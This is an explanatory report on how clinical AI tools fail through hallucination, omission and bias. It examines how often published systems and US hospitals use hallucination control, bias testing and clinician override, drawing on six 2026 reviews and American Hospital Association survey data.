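# Safeguards in clinical AI tools: hallucination control, bias mitigation and clinician override, and how often they are used

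## What do clinical AI tools do, how do they fail, and what are the safeguards?

Clinical AI tools are machine-learning programs whose output informs or records patient care. Hospitals and clinics use them to estimate which patients are about to fall ill, mark suspicious spots on scans, write up consultations, summarize long records, suggest diagnoses and treatments and, increasingly, carry out sequences of small tasks. All of these tools make mistakes, and three kinds of safeguard are meant to keep the mistakes from harming patients: controls on invented or unsupported output, measures against worse performance for some groups of patients, and the clinician's power to reject or correct the output.

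Safety depends heavily on the clinician. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing machine output, and calls the clinician the "final filter". It also warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Poor review matters more where other safeguards are weak or missing.

### What the tools produce

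A predictive model gives each patient a risk score or class. To predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), for example, software takes values such as blood pressure and white cell count from the patient's record, computes the risk, and sends an alert if it passes a preset threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

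Image-reading software marks a spot on an image or assigns the image a category. In breast screening, it may propose a score on the scale radiologists use. In colonoscopy, it highlights possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. In most of the trials of such tools that Sánchez reviews, a clinician made the final decision. The exception was a system for diabetic eye disease, which met its regulatory targets in a trial of 900 people without a specialist re-reading the images at the time.

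Large language models (LLMs) added tools that produce text. An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. Similar software drafts replies to patients' messages. Record summarisers condense a whole chart, and *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three already in use at the point of care: Epic's chart summarisation, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. The 5,000 hospital stays in the paper's dataset have 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per stay. A discharge summary has to condense the notes from one stay into a short narrative for the next doctor. LLMs also advise doctors, who type in a case and get back a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan.

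AI agents can also carry out tasks. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a list of contacts. An older tool only returns the list, while an agent retrieves the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot. In October 2026, Epic gave its own agents the ability to perform tasks inside other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Agents don't replace the older tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction, text generation and action as capabilities that can coexist in one system, so a single product may fail in several of the ways below.

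### Kinds of failure

A hallucination is output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by the patient's record or by medical evidence, such as a penicillin allergy that appears in a drafted note though nobody mentioned it. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that the field has no universally accepted definition, and that some earlier studies used the word for any inaccuracy. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for the scribe company Tortus, describe a workable test for drafted notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Two doctors compare every sentence of the note with the transcript, and any sentence the transcript doesn't support counts as a hallucination. They sort hallucinations into fabrications (invented facts), negations (a finding turned into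 its opposite), contextual errors (details mixed up between topics) and false claims about cause. An error is "major" if it could change diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

The type of hallucination can matter as much as the number. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese general hospital, applied the same scheme to 19 hallucinations. Five of the 12 contextual errors were major, compared with five of the six fabrications. With so few cases, this is weak evidence at best.

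An ordinary wrong prediction differs from a hallucination. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 10% risk of sepsis, and ten of them develop it. The score looks far too low for those ten, but it was exactly right for the group. The model based its prediction on data, and nobody could have checked the outcome in advance. A hallucinated allergy had no basis in the data, and anyone with the transcript could have checked it that day.

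An omission is clinically relevant information that the output leaves out, such as a discharge summary with no mention of a stroke five years earlier. Relevance matters because a summary is meant to leave things out. When Lin and colleagues compared source notes with summaries that doctors had written by hand, 63.5% of the source sentences had no counterpart in the summary. They therefore assess separately whether a clinician would have included a fact and whether the summary covers it, and count an omission only when a fact that a clinician would have included is missing. Competent doctors can differ on which facts to include.

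Bias means a systematic difference in a tool's errors or recommendations between patient groups that clinical need does not justify. A breast cancer model that scores women higher than men is not biased in this sense, because women are at higher risk. The standard example of bias is a commercial program for identifying patients who need extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues audited and Sánchez summarises. The program used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other equally sick patients, so the program selected too few Black patients.

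Bias can also work through omission. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* made male and female versions of 617 care records and had four models summarise both. One model, Gemma, produced different summaries for men and women, mostly because it left specific problems out of the texts about women. Hallucination does not appear to be the main cause, since a search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 hallucinated ones.

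Clinician override is the rejection, correction or replacement of an AI output, before or after it takes effect. For example, a nurse might dismiss a sepsis alert because she thinks the patient's fast pulse comes from pain. If the patient does have sepsis, this is a wrongful override, a wrong decision made in place of a correct output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a radiologist sees a worrying shadow but goes along with the software's suggestion of "benign". AHRQ distinguishes this from automation complacency, a lapse in monitoring that is most likely when a system is very reliable. A complacent radiologist might not look closely enough to see the shadow.

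### Why the errors are hard to see

LLMs write fluently whether or not they are right. AHRQ attributes this to their training, which rewards predicting the likeliest next word and includes no step that verifies facts. Hesitant wording in a colleague's note alerts a clinician to possible errors, but false sentences in an LLM-drafted note have the same even tone as the true ones around them. Sánchez suggests that AI advice can also be hard to check. A doctor can easily check a flag on a scan by looking at the spot, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He calls this a hypothesis, which seems fair, though it fits everyday experience of marking other people's work.

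Clinicians can't immediately check a risk score against an outcome. A patient with a high score may deteriorate tomorrow or never, and treatment makes it harder to tell whether the score was right. If the team gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient doesn't deteriorate, either the treatment worked or the patient never had sepsis. Many models also give no reason for the score, so the clinician has little basis for disputing it.

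A reviewer can catch a hallucination in a summary by looking for the source of each statement. Lin and colleagues point out that for omissions there is no fixed set of claims to verify. The reviewer has to go through the chart, decide what matters and then check whether the summary includes it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Some harm becomes visible only across many patients. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez notes, so they cannot tell whether a model misses most cases of sepsis. The audit of the spending-based program needed the records of 49,618 people. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), observes that patients and families typically detect harm early but mostly cannot see that an AI tool was involved. Staff may not know either, and may then attribute the harm to something else in their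 incident reports.

Xu and colleagues warn that agents' errors can cascade, with each step building on the last, before a person can step in. Someone reading a summary can correct a wrong date, but an agent working from the same date may already have cancelled a scan and messaged the patient.

### Three layers

It helps to picture the safeguards as layers, each with a different reach.

Controls inside the software act on every output. Developers can instruct the model to use only the transcript, or add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents or record entries and the model answers from them. They can also build in abstention, so that the model declines to answer when its support or confidence is too low, or run a separate check on the finished text. *CARE* (2026) is one such check for medical summaries. It flags sentences that the source does not support,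 shows important source sentences that are probably missing, and leaves the draft unchanged for a clinician to fix.

Testing and correction across patient groups apply to the tool as a whole, so they cannot catch an error in an individual patient's output. A hospital or developer measures errors separately for, say, women and men, then changes the training data, prediction target or threshold, or reconsiders buying the tool. Joyce and colleagues want health systems to treat bias as a patient-safety risk, because a sepsis model that underestimates risk in one group leads to fewer alerts and later treatment for those patients.

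The last safeguard is a person who can reject the tool's output. In principle, that person can catch any kind of error, including ones no developer foresaw, but in practice they may not review every output. Joyce and colleagues note that with AI agents, human review may begin only when a step crosses a risk threshold.

Layers of safeguards are worth having because their effects can multiply. Suppose a batch of drafts contains ten errors. If the software controls catch six and the clinician catches half of the remaining four, two get through. This assumes that the clinician's detection rate (the share of AI errors that a reviewer notices) is as high for those four as it would have been for the original ten. It may well be lower, because errors that slip past an automated check often look well supported, and reviewers become more complacent as mistakes get rarer.

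### One discharge summary

In this invented example, a 74-year-old woman spends six days in hospital with pneumonia. In her notes, "MS" means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A scan shows a small lung nodule, and the radiologist wants a repeat scan in three months. The physiotherapist writes that she can no longer manage stairs alone. On day three she has a stomach bleed, and the team stops her blood thinner.

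An LLM drafts the discharge summary and correctly notes that the blood thinner has been stopped. But the draft also includes a cardiology appointment that nobody booked, wrongly expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis", and omits the nodule and the stairs.

The software controls run first. The check flags the appointment because no source sentence supports it, but passes "multiple sclerosis" because "MS" appears in the notes. A detector like the one Lin and colleagues built ranks source sentences by how likely a clinician would be to include them. It flags the nodule, which ranks high and is missing from the draft, but not the stairs, which rank too low. The ranking is based on summaries that doctors wrote in the past, so if those doctors tended to leave such details out for women, the detector could learn to rank them lower for women.

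Group testing should have caught the missing detail about the stairs months earlier. Before buying the tool, the hospital could have used it to summarise a few hundred old records twice, switching the patient's sex the second time, and found that it left out mobility problems more often for women. If the hospital skipped this test, nobody reading this one summary can tell that the omission is part of a pattern.

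A tired doctor who met the patient that morning then reviews the draft. She deletes the appointment and adds the repeat scan, both of which the software had flagged, but she misses the multiple sclerosis error. That pattern is plausible. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Finally, she sees that the blood thinner is missing from the list of medicines and puts it back because she remembers that the patient came in on it. This is a wrongful override, and the restored entry is probably the most dangerous line in the document.

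### Recommended, reported, present, shown to work

Writing on these safeguards often mixes up four claims. A safeguard is recommended if a guideline or paper says tools should have it, and reported if a study or vendor says a tool has it. It is present if it is switched on in the version clinicians use. It works if it reduces the number of errors that reach patients, which only measurement can establish.

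There are many recommendations for safeguards in clinical AI tools. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, of which five were empirical studies or model evaluations and 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion. Joyce and colleagues make many recommendations, but they also say that health systems have no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when clinicians use these tools.

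Descriptions of a clinical AI tool don't reliably show which safeguards are in use. A paper may omit a safeguard that the tool has, and a vendor's brochure may describe one that a hospital has turned off. Often nobody has checked for failures such as hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* covers 11 studies, only two of which counted hallucinations. The other nine offer no evidence that the models were free of them.

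Clinician override has the widest gap between how often it is present and how often it has been shown to work, because almost any tool with an edit box or a "dismiss" button has it in some form. Xu and colleagues include only agents with human oversight in their catalogue, so every agent in it has the safeguard, at least nominally. They grade the evidence for each agent on a four-level scale: E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation), E1 (early observation or simulation), E2 (a prospective study of its effect on clinical work) and E3 (a randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients). Most of the agents are at E0, and none is above E1.

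## How often do published clinical AI systems include each safeguard?

In published reviews, the share of clinical AI systems with hallucination control ranges from half to all, and the share with human oversight ranges from none to nearly two-thirds. Nobody seems to have properly counted bias mitigation. Reviewers collect the studies on a topic and record what each one describes. Most of the variation comes from their choices about which studies to include and what to count, so the percentages mean little on their own.

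Six reviews from 2026 include counts relevant to the three safeguards. Two of them cover chatbots for people with cancer. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 reports on conversational software for psychological support. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) is narrower, covering eight studies of LLM chatbots that can hold a conversation over several exchanges.

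*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or an older system. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 studies of systems that pair an LLM with explicit rules or a structured store of medical knowledge. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues) sorts 247 LLM evaluations into 11 domains, including fairness, privacy and security. The last source is the Alzheimer's review, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*.

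In the table, "not counted" means that the reviewers did not record the item, whatever the studies contained.

| Review | Sample | Hallucination control | Bias mitigation | Clinician override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorenshtein and colleagues | 21 studies of LLMs with rules or structured knowledge | 21 of 21 had a control | Not counted | Not counted |
| Shen and colleagues | 24 reports on cancer support chatbots | 12 of 24 described accuracy or hallucination control | Not counted | 15 of 24 described some human or expert oversight |
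| Jeong and colleagues | 8 studies of LLM cancer chatbots | 5 of 8 used RAG | Not counted | 2 of 8 described expert involvement |
| Naye and colleagues | 11 studies of decision support in primary care | Not counted; 4 of 11 described some risk mitigation | Not counted | 0 of 11 reported agreement or override |
| Alzheimer's review | 11 LLM studies | Control not counted; 2 of 11 measured hallucinations | Not counted | Not counted; 0 of 11 tested use in clinical workflows |
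| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 LLM evaluations | Control not counted; 44 of 247 evaluated prevention of misinformation | Mitigation not counted; 93 of 247 evaluated fairness and inclusiveness | Not counted |

None of these reviews counts all three safeguards in one sample. Shen and colleagues count two, the most of any. The cells in each column count different things, so adding them up wouldn't give a meaningful total. The two cancer reviews also probably share some studies, since both include a ChatGPT counselling study and a generative chatbot for young patients.

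### Hallucination control

The review's selection criteria nearly guaranteed that all 21 systems would have a hallucination control. Gorenshtein and colleagues included a study only if rules or structured knowledge were active while the LLM produced its answer, and such a component is more or less a hallucination control. They read 121 papers in full and rejected 100, of which 82 described LLM systems without the required component. If none of those 82 had any control, the share across both groups would be 21 of 103, or about 20%. The real share is surely higher, because the criteria also excluded ordinary RAG over plain text, which is another hallucination control. These counts don't show how much higher.

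Human oversight is universal in Xu and colleagues' catalogue of AI agents for the same reason.

Even among the 21 studies, what counts as "control" varies. In the weakest of the four designs that Gorenshtein and colleagues describe, the LLM turns text into structured facts and the software files them without checking whether they are true. In six studies, hallucinations got past the rules. One system produced "Sepsis caused by exercise" even though it could draw on a structured map of medical knowledge. The review also lists the mechanisms used in only 15 studies, so readers can't tell what the control was in the other six of the 21.

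Another reason for caution about this review is that its text rates all 21 studies as at high risk of bias (in the statistical sense, meaning a study's design could distort its result), while its table gives that rating to six.

In the Alzheimer's review, the 2 of 11 refers to studies that measured hallucinations, whether or not they tried to control them. In one, researchers had two models extract cognitive test scores from clinical notes and found three hallucinated scores from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2. In the other, clinicians found no fabricated content in 60 answers to carers' questions. Neither study added a retrieval system to the model. The study that did, of a chatbot for carers, did not count hallucinations, so a reviewer counting controls would pick out a different study and get a different number. Two of the 11 studies used language-model technology to classify brain scans, a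 task that leaves little room for hallucination in the usual sense.

The number of studies counted as having a safeguard can depend heavily on how the safeguard is defined. Jeong and colleagues list three of their eight studies as reporting no strategy for reducing risk. But another of their tables shows that all three used RAG, which they describe elsewhere as a way to reduce hallucinations. By their definition, which excludes RAG, four of the eight studies had some mitigation (expert involvement, a route to emergency help, or the removal of poorly performing models), and including RAG raises the count to seven. The eighth study, of a chatbot that collects patients' symptom reports, is on neither the list of studies with mitigation nor the list of those without.

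The figure of 12 of 24 in Shen and colleagues has a different problem, which is that only nine of the 23 projects behind those reports used an LLM or other generative AI as their main system. The rest included smart speakers, a social robot and chatbots that follow rules or look up answers. A chatbot that can only return text a nurse wrote in advance has little scope to invent anything, so its developers may have had no hallucination control to report. It would be fairer to count only the generative systems.

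### Bias mitigation

The only number in the bias column is doubtful. Matsuoka and colleagues found that 93 of 247 studies (38%) evaluated fairness and inclusiveness. Only accuracy was evaluated more often, in 143 studies. But the team identified fairness by the words "bias", "fair", "acceptability", "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study in which doctors rated whether a chatbot's answers were concise could count as a fairness evaluation even if nobody had compared two groups of patients.

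The reviewers used an LLM, GPT-5 mini, to help with the sorting, then checked whether each result's domain matched the type of measurement. It did 98.9% of the time. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that it was correct, since "concise" was filed under fairness. The reviewers report that fairness had the lowest average score of any domain, 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and take this as a sign that models struggle to produce equitable output. That conclusion doesn't follow if some of the fairness scores measured brevity.

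Probably well under 93 studies actually compared patient groups. Even fewer will have attempted mitigation, which means trying to fix any bias they found.

The review's safety figures are lower. Of the 247 studies, 44 evaluated prevention of misinformation, 23 control of harmful information, 20 management of high-risk uses, two privacy and none security. The misinformation count has the same weakness as the fairness figure, because its search words include "usefulness" and "relevance". The review gives no number for a separate domain called overall safety, but it describes safety as almost entirely absent.

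The other five reviews had no category for bias mitigation, so they don't show whether the studies attempted it. They do offer an indirect check, because a study can't compare groups without recording who belongs to them. Only four of the 24 reports in Shen and colleagues gave patients' race or ethnicity, so at most four could have published a comparison by race or ethnicity. Reporting was somewhat better for decision support in primary care, where five of the eight studies that gave patient numbers reported ethnicity. However, reporting ethnicity doesn't mean a study tested whether the tool worked equally well for each group.

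### Clinician override

Shen and colleagues found human oversight in 15 of 24 chatbot reports, but they warn that this does not mean 15 systems were clinically monitored. Their definition of oversight included developing or approving content, reviewing answers, monitoring conversations live, supervising care and referring patients on. The person responsible could be a nurse, doctor, psychologist, researcher or member of the technical team. A psychologist who approved a chatbot's material before launch would therefore count the same as a nurse who reads every conversation.

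The count of crisis arrangements is more informative. Eight of the 24 reports described escalation, referral or some other response to high risk. Even these arrangements aren't quite clinician override, since the software may determine when a person gets involved. With a chatbot, the patient has usually read the answer before a clinician could correct it.

Human involvement in a study can also be mistaken for oversight in care. Trial staff follow patients, check outputs and step in when something goes wrong, but much of that may stop when the trial ends. Gorenshtein and colleagues report human evaluation in all 21 of their studies, where the smallest panels had three to five raters. This evaluation tests the system but doesn't let a clinician stop an output before it reaches a patient, so it isn't in the override column.

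By contrast, Naye and colleagues looked for any report of how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, and found none in 11 studies. Yet the clinicians almost certainly could override it. Three studies described the tool as supporting the clinician's decision, and the reviewers inferred this for the rest. The rate of override as a safeguard in these studies could therefore be near 100% if it counts whether clinicians could override the AI, or 0% if it counts whether the study reported how often they did.

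That inference doesn't apply to all of the tools. One predicted which shingles vaccination reminders clinicians would ignore, and hid them. The reviewers entered "not applicable" under who made the final decision, which seems right because clinicians can't reject a reminder they never see.

Some of the 11 studies came close to measuring how often clinicians agreed with the tool. In one, researchers tracked whether doctors followed guideline recommendations before and after the tool was introduced. In a trial of software that detects a weakly pumping heart from a routine heart tracing, they counted how many high-risk patients had the follow-up scan that the alert suggested. These figures give a rough idea of how often clinicians followed advice, but they don't separate doctors who disagreed with it from those who never opened the email. A remote physiotherapy programme's team routinely compared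 the algorithm's decisions with the clinicians' and presumably knew the agreement rate, but the published study doesn't include it.

Clinician overrides are not especially hard to count. Naye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than 50% of ordinary medication alerts, and in some cases more than 73%.

Their 4 of 11 for risk mitigation needs similar care. The four studies have little in common:

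- In a home-monitoring service for COVID-19, the patient had to confirm a severe alert before it went to the emergency services.
- The physiotherapy programme kept a human in the loop and ran the comparisons described above.
- The team behind the vaccination tool had a monitoring dashboard and retrained the model every day.
- In a study of a depression tool, the developers corrected software errors that came up during the trial.

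All of these are sensible, but the last is ordinary software maintenance, and only the second clearly involves a clinician checking the AI's decisions. Three of the 11 studies reported errors or malfunctions, mostly technical ones such as poor images and software faults. These reports give very little information about how often the AI's advice was wrong.

### When a paper says nothing

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors beforehand. The article doesn't name the review this figure comes from, so readers can't check which deployments it covered or what counted as a formal mechanism. Until someone identifies that review, the figure is a lead to follow up and shouldn't count as evidence.

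Even if the count is right, it doesn't support Yesil's claim that "human oversight vanishes the moment the software goes live". The 12 studies don't describe any such oversight, but that doesn't show there was none. The oversight in question also seems to be a way for clinicians to report problems so that someone can fix the model. A hospital could lack this even if its doctors rejected individual outputs every day.

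There are also published counterexamples. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose operators had consultants re-read cases after launch and tracked the ones the AI had missed. Another team monitored technical failures and collected user feedback.

In their review, Shen and colleagues recorded missing information as "not reported" and wrote that this was not evidence of absence. Matsuoka and colleagues make a similar point about privacy and security in theirs. People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out this caution.

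A little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose 12 of 24 papers describe a hallucination control and the other 12 say nothing. If every description is accurate, the true share lies anywhere between 50% and 100%. To narrow that down, one needs to know how often authors who have a safeguard bother to mention it:

true share = reported share ÷ share of systems with the safeguard whose authors mention it

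If 50% of papers report a safeguard, and 80% of the papers whose systems have it mention it, the true share is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The 80% is an invented figure, and none of the six reviews estimates the real one. For override in primary care, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so we can't tell from the count alone whether clinicians could override the tools. Loose definitions can make a count too high, because some of the "oversight" it includes may not be a safeguard.

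If a technical paper doesn't mention a hallucination control, that is probably fair evidence that the system had none, since a team that built one would have good reason to describe it, often as the main point of the paper. A missing mention of override is very weak evidence that doctors couldn't ignore the system's suggestions, because that freedom is so ordinary that authors may not think to mention it.

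### From published studies to real use

Many of the systems in these reviews were not in routine use, and clinicians have little chance to override a tool they are not using to treat patients. Shen and colleagues found that all 23 projects had a function for giving information, but only 13 had delivered it in a working system. The others had planned it, simulated it or discussed it with patients. Five of the eight studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed were development studies, and none of the 11 Alzheimer's studies tested the model in a clinical workflow.

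The primary care review is the most relevant to practice because its tools were available to clinicians who were treating patients, but it is rather dated. Seven of the 11 studies were first published between 2019 and 2021, and none of the tools is described as an LLM. Matsuoka and colleagues searched for studies in January 2025, so their counts leave out nearly two years of work on newer models.

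There is little research on clinical AI tools after launch. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for evidence on how clinical AI performs after development and included 18 studies. Only some of these involved live monitoring, mostly in wealthy countries and often in radiology. In one, the hospital ran the model in real time but hid its output from clinicians, so they could not have overridden it. The reviewers did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, which might describe everyday safeguards.

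Most commercial products do not appear in this literature. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 12 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the US to a peer-reviewed publication. Hospital surveys and device filings are better sources on what is in use.

The published studies don't seem to err in a known direction about how often safeguards are used. Researchers may build elaborate controls that hospitals would never pay for, and one system in Gorenshtein and colleagues cost 100 times as much to run. But a commercial product may have warnings, an edit box and a support line that a research prototype doesn't need.

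The counts are much better evidence of what researchers have measured. The 0 of 11 result means that a clinic choosing a decision-support tool can't learn from the comparative studies how often clinicians elsewhere rejected the tool's advice, or whether they were right to.

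## How often do hospitals and marketed products include them?

In 2024, about three-quarters of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested at least one of them for bias, and a little over half had tested all or most of them. These are the best national figures for any of the three safeguards. The survey they come from doesn't cover clinician override, including how often clinicians reject the software's output. Companies that sell AI devices publish little about how their products perform in different patient groups.

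### The hospital survey

Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA) sends the chief executive of each US hospital a questionnaire on information technology. The person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two years of answers for the federal health IT office, which funds the survey.

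Between April and September 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals answered the questionnaire, a response rate of 51%, down from 58% in 2023. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that reply less often, based on size, ownership, region and a few other traits. This can't correct for hospitals that ignored the questionnaire because they had little to report about AI. If many hospitals did so, the true rates of testing are lower than the published ones.

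"Predictive AI" here includes both machine learning and older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which intensive care units have long used to estimate a patient's risk of dying. By this definition, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their records software in 2024. Those hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
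|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that check at least some of their models hardly changed in a year. The improvement came from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more.

The "don't know" answers appear to be included in the total. If so, only about 5% of hospitals reported testing none of their models for bias, and the true share that had tested any lies between 74% and 95%. A head of IT who answered "don't know" may not have been involved in the evaluation, so a test could have taken place and influenced decisions without their knowledge. Only 41% of hospitals named IT staff among those accountable for evaluating models, while 66% named a dedicated AI committee and 60% named department heads.

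### Where the 61% and 44% come from

Two older figures, both from the 2023 survey, are quoted far more often. Of hospitals with predictive models, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. This University of Minnesota news item describes a *Health Affairs* paper by the university's Paige Nong and her colleagues. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that less than half of hospitals were evaluating these tools for bias.

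That is well below the 73% that Chang and colleagues give for the same year, but closer to their figures for all or most models, which are 63% and 44%. The widely quoted numbers almost certainly include only hospitals that tested most of their models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) support this reading in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, where they describe the earlier finding as slightly less than half of hospitals "consistently" doing local evaluation. Nong also led the earlier study. The remaining difference between 61% and 63% may come from how the two teams treated incomplete answers.

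Most hospitals did test for bias in 2023, contrary to the claim that most didn't, but fewer than half tested most of their models. The 44% for 2023 and the 74% for 2024 measure different things, so the 30-point gap between them overstates the change. The like-for-like change was either 13 percentage points or one, depending on the measure.

The same mistake seems to appear in the research literature. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US rules for hospital AI, reports that 56.9% of adopting hospitals conducted bias assessments. This appears to be the 57% that assessed all or most of their models, with that qualification left out.

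Everson and colleagues report slightly lower rates for 2024, from the same survey. They found that 66% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias, and that 53% monitored them after launch. Their sample of 1,752 model users is wider than the 1,587 in the federal brief, partly because it includes hospitals whose models run outside the records software. It also shows how the checks overlap:

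- 47% of hospitals did all three checks on all or most models.
- 21% did one or two of them.
- 33% did none of them at that level.

The last group includes hospitals that had tested some of their models, so Everson and colleagues are too harsh when they describe it as hospitals that followed none of these practices.

These percentages are shares of hospitals, not of models. A hospital that tested six of its ten models and one that tested all ten both count under "all or most". A patient therefore can't tell from the survey whether the model used in her care was tested.

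### Which hospitals lag

Chang and colleagues break down the 2024 results by hospital type. The figures below are the shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually far from any other hospital.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
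| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are the furthest behind in testing their models, and they aren't catching up. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals in health systems that tested all or most models for bias rose from 46% to 62%, while the share of independent hospitals that did so went from 30% to 31%. The share of independent hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. Almost all of the national improvement must have come from hospitals in health systems.

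Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems), so the gap in testing affects fewer patients than readers might infer from the table. But independent hospitals that do buy a model are the least likely to test whether it suits their patients.

For-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and bias at the same rate, 83% in 2024 and 85% in 2023. This is odd because testing for bias takes more work, and every other type of hospital does less of it than accuracy testing. The most likely explanation is that a few large chains own most of these hospitals and give the same answers for all of them. A chain with a hundred hospitals that tests a model once can add a hundred hospitals to the total. The survey allows this because it accepts tests on data from the wider health system, but a model can work well across a chain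 and badly in one of its hospitals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which draws on the *Health Affairs* paper, reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, presumably because the same staff can build and test a model. About a quarter of hospitals with predictive models relied entirely on those from their records vendor. These hospitals most need a local check, since the vendor developed the models on other hospitals' patients.

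Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were also more likely to report testing than hospitals that used them to plan outpatient follow-up or automate billing. Nong and her colleagues suggest that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as lower risk. The spending-based program that selected too few Black patients supports this view, since it was used to decide who should get extra care, not to diagnose.

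### Evaluating bias isn't reducing it

The questionnaire covers whether hospitals evaluated their models for bias, but not what they found or what they did next. For example, a hospital might learn that its sepsis model misses 30% of cases in one group and 15% in another, and keep using it with the same threshold. If it answered "all models" to the question on bias, it would be counted the same as a hospital that changed the threshold or dropped the product. The 74% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hospitals that have found and reduced bias through local testing, leaving aside any that answered "don't know", and the real share could be far lower.

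The survey also sets no standard for the bias check. Its example is testing whether the rate of false alarms is the same for patients of different races, but a hospital could report a bias check after a much cruder comparison, or after a single one done years ago.

In a smaller survey, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS questioned more than two dozen health system leaders. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026), 92% said that they evaluated outside companies' AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal testing protocols to limited pilots and informal approaches, and only 44% had a dedicated data platform or test environment. The sample is very small; if there were 25 respondents, 92% would be 23 people.

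Even large organisations often describe their AI arrangements as unfinished. In a 2025 survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association, 18% of health systems reported a mature AI programme. Three-quarters of those had more than $1 billion a year in net patient revenue, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

### The gap around generative AI

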